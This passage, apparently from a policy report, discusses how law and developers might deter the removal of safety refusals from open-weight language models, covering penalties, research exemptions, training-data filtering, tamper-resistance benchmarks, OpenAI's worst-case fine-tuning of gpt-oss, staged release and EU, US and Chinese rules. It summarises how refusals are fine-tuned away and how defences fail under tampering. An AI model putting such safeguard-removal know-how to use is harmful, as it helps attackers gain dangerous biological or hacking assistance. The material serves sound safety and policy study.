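which few juries would consider fair. If a publisher earns $2,000 in donations and has a 20% chance of punishment, a penalty just above $10,000 is enough. Penalties for private alteration should also be lower than those for publishing. Otherwise, someone who has already altered a model has nothing more to lose by sharing it.

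### Exemptions for safety researchers

Researchers remove safeguards to measure how easily others could remove them and to develop models that resist removal. A ban without a research exemption would stop this work first at law-abiding institutions.

Sport handles legitimate use mainly through permission. An athlete who needs a prohibited medicine applies for a therapeutic use exemption, and a positive test consistent with that exemption is not a violation. The Code is more flexible about possession and allows other justifications, such as a team doctor carrying drugs for emergencies.

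A permit system for AI research would give researchers certainty, but an official would have to judge each application, and independent researchers might wait months or not qualify. A defence at trial would need no permit, but researchers would have to risk prosecution to use it. The UK's planned defence for testing image generators depends on government authorisation, a requirement that is easier to justify for abuse imagery than for ordinary language models.

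An exemption based on conduct would probably work better for language models. Researchers could alter a model if they first filed a short notice with the regulator, kept the altered weights secure and did not publish them. They would add the file hash of each altered version to the notice, so that someone whose altered model appeared on a hub could not invent a research project afterwards. Researchers could still publish their findings, though a detailed description of a new removal method might help others as much as the weights would.

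### Fines on firms and prosecution of individuals

Firms are easier to penalise than individuals because they have assets, keep records and cannot easily work anonymously. A regulator can also seek a civil fine, which usually requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. If a company earns $2 million by selling access to an altered model and has a 25% chance of being fined, a fine above $8 million would remove the incentive.

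A large fine works for a company the size of Volkswagen, which paid billions of dollars over its defeat devices, but not for a small company with $1 million in assets, whose owners could let it fail and start another. A legislature could make managers who consented to the violation liable too, as the UK does for image generators. A regulator could also bar them from running a similar service, which deters people who cannot pay a fine.

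Prosecutors should be more selective with individuals, because prison is a severe punishment and a series of cases against hobbyists could turn the public against the ban. The US Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases over emissions tampering alone, but National Law Review found signs that it would still prosecute tampering alongside other crimes, such as smuggling. Similarly, a legislature could set a longer sentence for fraud or hacking if the offender knowingly used a model without safeguards. Police investigating the fraud would already have grounds to seize the offender's computer, and they could find a model there that the offender had never published.

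## Placing duties on developers before release

Police can find an altered model on a fraudster's computer, but they rarely have grounds to search the computers of people whose only crime is altering a model. A legislature can instead place duties on the original developer, who is easy to identify and can change the model before anyone downloads it. Vehicle regulators have similarly required manufacturers to build engines that resist tampering.

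### Vehicles that resist tampering

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), or Euro 7, is the European Union's newest emissions standard. Its preamble calls the removal of pollution controls "a well-known problem" and asks for the highest possible security protection, including security certificates. According to the trade publication HGV Ireland, the parts that manufacturers must protect include the engine control unit, the fuel injection system, the pollution controls and the odometer. Further EU rules provide for manufacturers to declare that they comply with the anti-tampering and cybersecurity requirements. One common form of protection is a digital signature, where the engine's computer accepts new software only if the manufacturer has signed it with a secret key.

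Euro 7 also requires vehicles to monitor their emissions on the road and warn the driver when the controls need repair. According to the preamble, existing diagnostic systems do not detect faults accurately or promptly enough. Such systems also did little to stop tampering in the United States, where sellers of defeat devices reprogrammed them.

The new standard covers newly launched models first, and every car and van on sale must meet it from 29 November 2027, according to Automotive IQ's *Meeting Euro 7 Regulations*. Even a very effective lock would reduce tampering only slowly, as owners replace older vehicles.

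Anti-tampering measures can also block legitimate repairs. Euro 7 therefore bars manufacturers from denying independent companies the information and tools they strictly need to develop and install replacement parts. AI developers face a similar conflict, because many people choose open-weight models so that they can fine-tune them.

A model's weights cannot check a signature, and any program that can read the weight file can change it. So a developer who wants an open-weight model to resist tampering has to change what the model learns or how it responds to further training.

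### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material, such as detailed virology, from the text they use to train a model. If someone later strips out the model's refusals, it will answer questions about biological weapons, but its answers will contain little information because it was never trained on that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea for the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. The filter had two stages:

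1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
2. The strictest version of the filter removed all the remaining documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones.

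Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse on this biology than the unfiltered one, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

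The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards in the study.

In absolute terms, this is still a modest barrier. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two AI chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost

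2 × 17 × $3 ≈ $100.

Good data is harder to get. The biology texts came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result. If a group succeeded and published its retrained model, others would not need the data.

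### Where filtering fails

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The failure matters less for information that is easy to find, since a person who can find the right document could read it without the model.

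The same researchers added false biology to the training data, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows, but not how it can be made to behave. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to turn toxic, probably because insulting someone or agreeing to a request takes no rare knowledge. Filtering therefore limits the harm that removing safeguards can do only in subjects where the harm depends on specialised facts, and it does not prevent the removal itself.

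OpenAI had less success with filtering for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving the data is a weak measure, since a fact that appears in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500.

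Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering data works better when a developer removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a niche topic. Developers often do not disclose how much they removed, which makes their results hard to compare. Hacking is a particularly difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering text would also do little about skills that a model learns through practice, which is how GLM-5.3 learned to hack.

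### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Developers can also try to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. One approach is to simulate tampering repeatedly during training and adjust the weights so that the tampering has less effect. The aim is to make removal harder rather than impossible, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison so far, *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five with special defences, to nine kinds of tampering. An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried different settings and kept the most harmful result from those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam by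 no more than 10%.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can leave a model too impaired to be much help with any crime. Without that limit, one model's exam accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

Three versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct show the trade-off that developers face:

| Version | Highest harmfulness score after tampering | Exam accuracy before tampering |
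|---|---|---|
| No special defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL, a form of circuit breaking | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR, which simulates tampering during training | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR made the model somewhat more resistant but much less useful. About 8 points of its lost accuracy came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests while preserving the model's abilities. Larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 in a smaller trial, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

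Some defences helped against weaker tampering. When the researchers limited the training to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. CRL also reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning. These methods could keep hobbyists from weakening a model by accident, but they don't stop deliberate attempts.

The benchmark did not test data filtering, so its results are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues. But it gives regulators a reason to distrust developers' own figures. Papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas independent testers have found that the best methods last several hundred.

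None of these defences could satisfy a law that required a model's refusals to survive determined fine-tuning. Such a law would in effect ban open-weight releases, much as the EU's old crop rules blocked edited plants by requiring a detection method that nobody could supply. A duty to filter training data is more realistic, though a regulator would have to inspect the data or the developer's records to enforce it.

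### Testing the worst case before release

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer learns little about the danger of releasing a model by testing them. The developer needs to know what the model could do without them. In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as harmful as possible, measures the result, and keeps the altered weights secret.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was the first large example. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to excel at biology and at hacking.

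The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, with web access.

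Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. No model in the comparison, including the altered one, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models but would not significantly advance their capabilities, and released the weights.

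OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so the study probably understates what those models could do and overstates how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers may also have missed ways to make gpt-oss more dangerous. For instance, they had no examples of previously unknown software flaws to train it on, and they did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. A test like this shows that a model can reach at least a certain level of harm, but it cannot rule out greater harm from an attacker with better resources or next year's methods.

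Comparing each release with existing models has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose developers may release any model that is no more than 5% better at a dangerous task than the best open model available. After ten such releases, the best open model could be

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as good as at the start, a 63% increase, although every step looked small. A rule therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

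OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it chose the tests, the attacker's assumed budget and the acceptable level of risk for a product it wanted to release. A regulator could reduce this conflict by having an independent laboratory repeat the harmful training, but the laboratory would need strong security to stop the altered weights from leaking.

### Releasing a model in stages

Worst-case testing is now part of published guidance in China. In a framework they wrote in 2026, the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai call it a necessary step before an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because open release makes a model available to everyone at once.

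They sort models into three zones. A developer may release a green-zone model's weights in full if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. A red-zone model stays unreleased. A yellow-zone model falls between the two and calls for restricted or staged release. In a staged release, the developer might give access first to security experts, then to paying customers through its own servers, and finally to anyone who wants to download the model. The developer can stop at any point before the last step.

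Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered broader access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Researchers at Anthropic still got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

Staged release delays the risk from public weights but reduces it only if defenders use the extra time. Software companies can fix flaws that a model finds during the first stage, leaving fewer for attackers once the weights are public. A few months would help much less against a biological threat, because vaccines and laboratory controls take longer to develop.

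The framework is voluntary and leaves much to judgement. Developers are expected to weigh the model's abilities against the likely attackers, where people will use it and society's capacity to cope, but the framework has no separate test for each factor, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the same problem across the industry, where one company may consider a model too dangerous to release while another publishes its equivalent with minimal evaluation.

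### The dispute over restricting release

Supporters of restriction point out that developers cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, whereas waiting only delays some benefits. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can keep the risks under control. They concede that open-weight models had not caused widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

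Opponents point to what restriction would take away:

- **Research.** Scientists who study how a model works internally need its weights, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's safety claims.
- **Competition.** A small company can build on an open model without the expense of training its own or depending on a rival's service.
- **Privacy.** A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company.

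Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that the losses would fall heavily on poorer countries. A 2024 study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere can download and adapt an open model. Without one, it would have to send its data to a foreign company. Gomes also argues that restriction would push people towards smuggled chips, unsupervised providers and other places where regulators see less.

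His evidence for this displacement is mixed. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, which shows that buyers will evade controls on hardware. But smugglers would first have to steal a model that its developer had kept secret. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. Those tools were publicly available services, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do without open weights.

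Gomes also argues that restricting weights would leave closed models vulnerable, since Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of a closed model as well as an open one. This is true, but the company that runs a closed model can check its customers, inspect their training data and withdraw the altered version, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy.

Gomes would build controls into chips instead of restricting release. The controls would verify what the chips were running and limit unapproved work. They would have to cover very small jobs, since removing safeguards can take minutes on a home computer. The many chips already in use have no such controls.

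Foreign releases are the hardest problem for supporters of restriction. If an equally capable model is already available from another country, withholding a domestic one barely hinders attackers, and its users still lose some benefit. The value of restriction therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

The gap between open and closed models has shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By mid-2026, the gap on common benchmarks was 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability measured.

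On these figures, withholding the weights of the most advanced models would delay uncontrolled access to their abilities by perhaps 3 to 12 months, unless developers in China also withheld theirs. That could be long enough to repair important software. The United States and China would have to agree on a limit for the effect to last.

### What the law requires of developers

None of the three largest jurisdictions has a general ban on releasing a capable model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary.

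When Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in July 2025, the United States had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models, and the main federal commitments since then have been voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act binds the largest developers, whether or not they release weights. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The Act relies on disclosure and does not prohibit release above a set level of danger.

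The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but exempts free and open-source models from some of these requirements. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Because developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

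The threshold leaves out some capable models. By the estimate used earlier, training a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below 10²⁵. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but its developer does not have the additional duties automatically. Somebody who then removes the model's safeguards will almost never do enough computing to become a provider under the EU's rule on modifiers. In that case, neither the developer nor the modifier has a duty under the Act to test what the altered model can do.

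China's 2023 interim measures cover generative AI services based on both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the measures mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on the particular dangers of advanced models. Guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee goes further. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses.

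The AI Act also applies to foreign developers who put a model on the EU market. In practice, the EU has the most influence over companies that want to sell other products there. A foreign developer that gives its weights away and has no staff, customers or assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and Europeans could still download the model from a server abroad.
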